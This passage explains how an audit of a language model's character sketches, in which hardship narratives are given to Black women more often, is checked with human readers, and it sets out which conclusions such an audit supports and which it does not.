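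Finally, 60 Black women and 60 white women read a selection of sketches from each group and learn what the publisher plans to do with them. Of the Black women, 33 say the difference reinforces a harmful stereotype, 18 disagree and 9 are unsure. Of the white women, 21 say it is harmful. The auditor reports both results and the reasons people gave. Some of the Black women like heroines who overcome hardship but object to the model giving that story to Black girls so much more often.

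A language model would be a poor replacement for these readers. In Giskard's study, models' ratings of harm correlated with people's at 0.62, but models underrated the harm of stereotypes about religion, immigration and income. Giskard balanced its human raters by gender but did not recruit them from the groups described, so their ratings may also differ from those of people in these groups.

The audit would justify saying, "With these five prompts, the model mentioned overcoming hardship in 18% of sketches of women with Black-associated names and 11% of sketches of women with matched white-associated names, and 33 of the 60 Black women we asked considered the difference a harmful stereotype." It would not justify saying, "This model does more harm to Black women than its competitors do," because the auditor tested only one model and did not measure how the sketches affect readers or how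 the model treats anyone.
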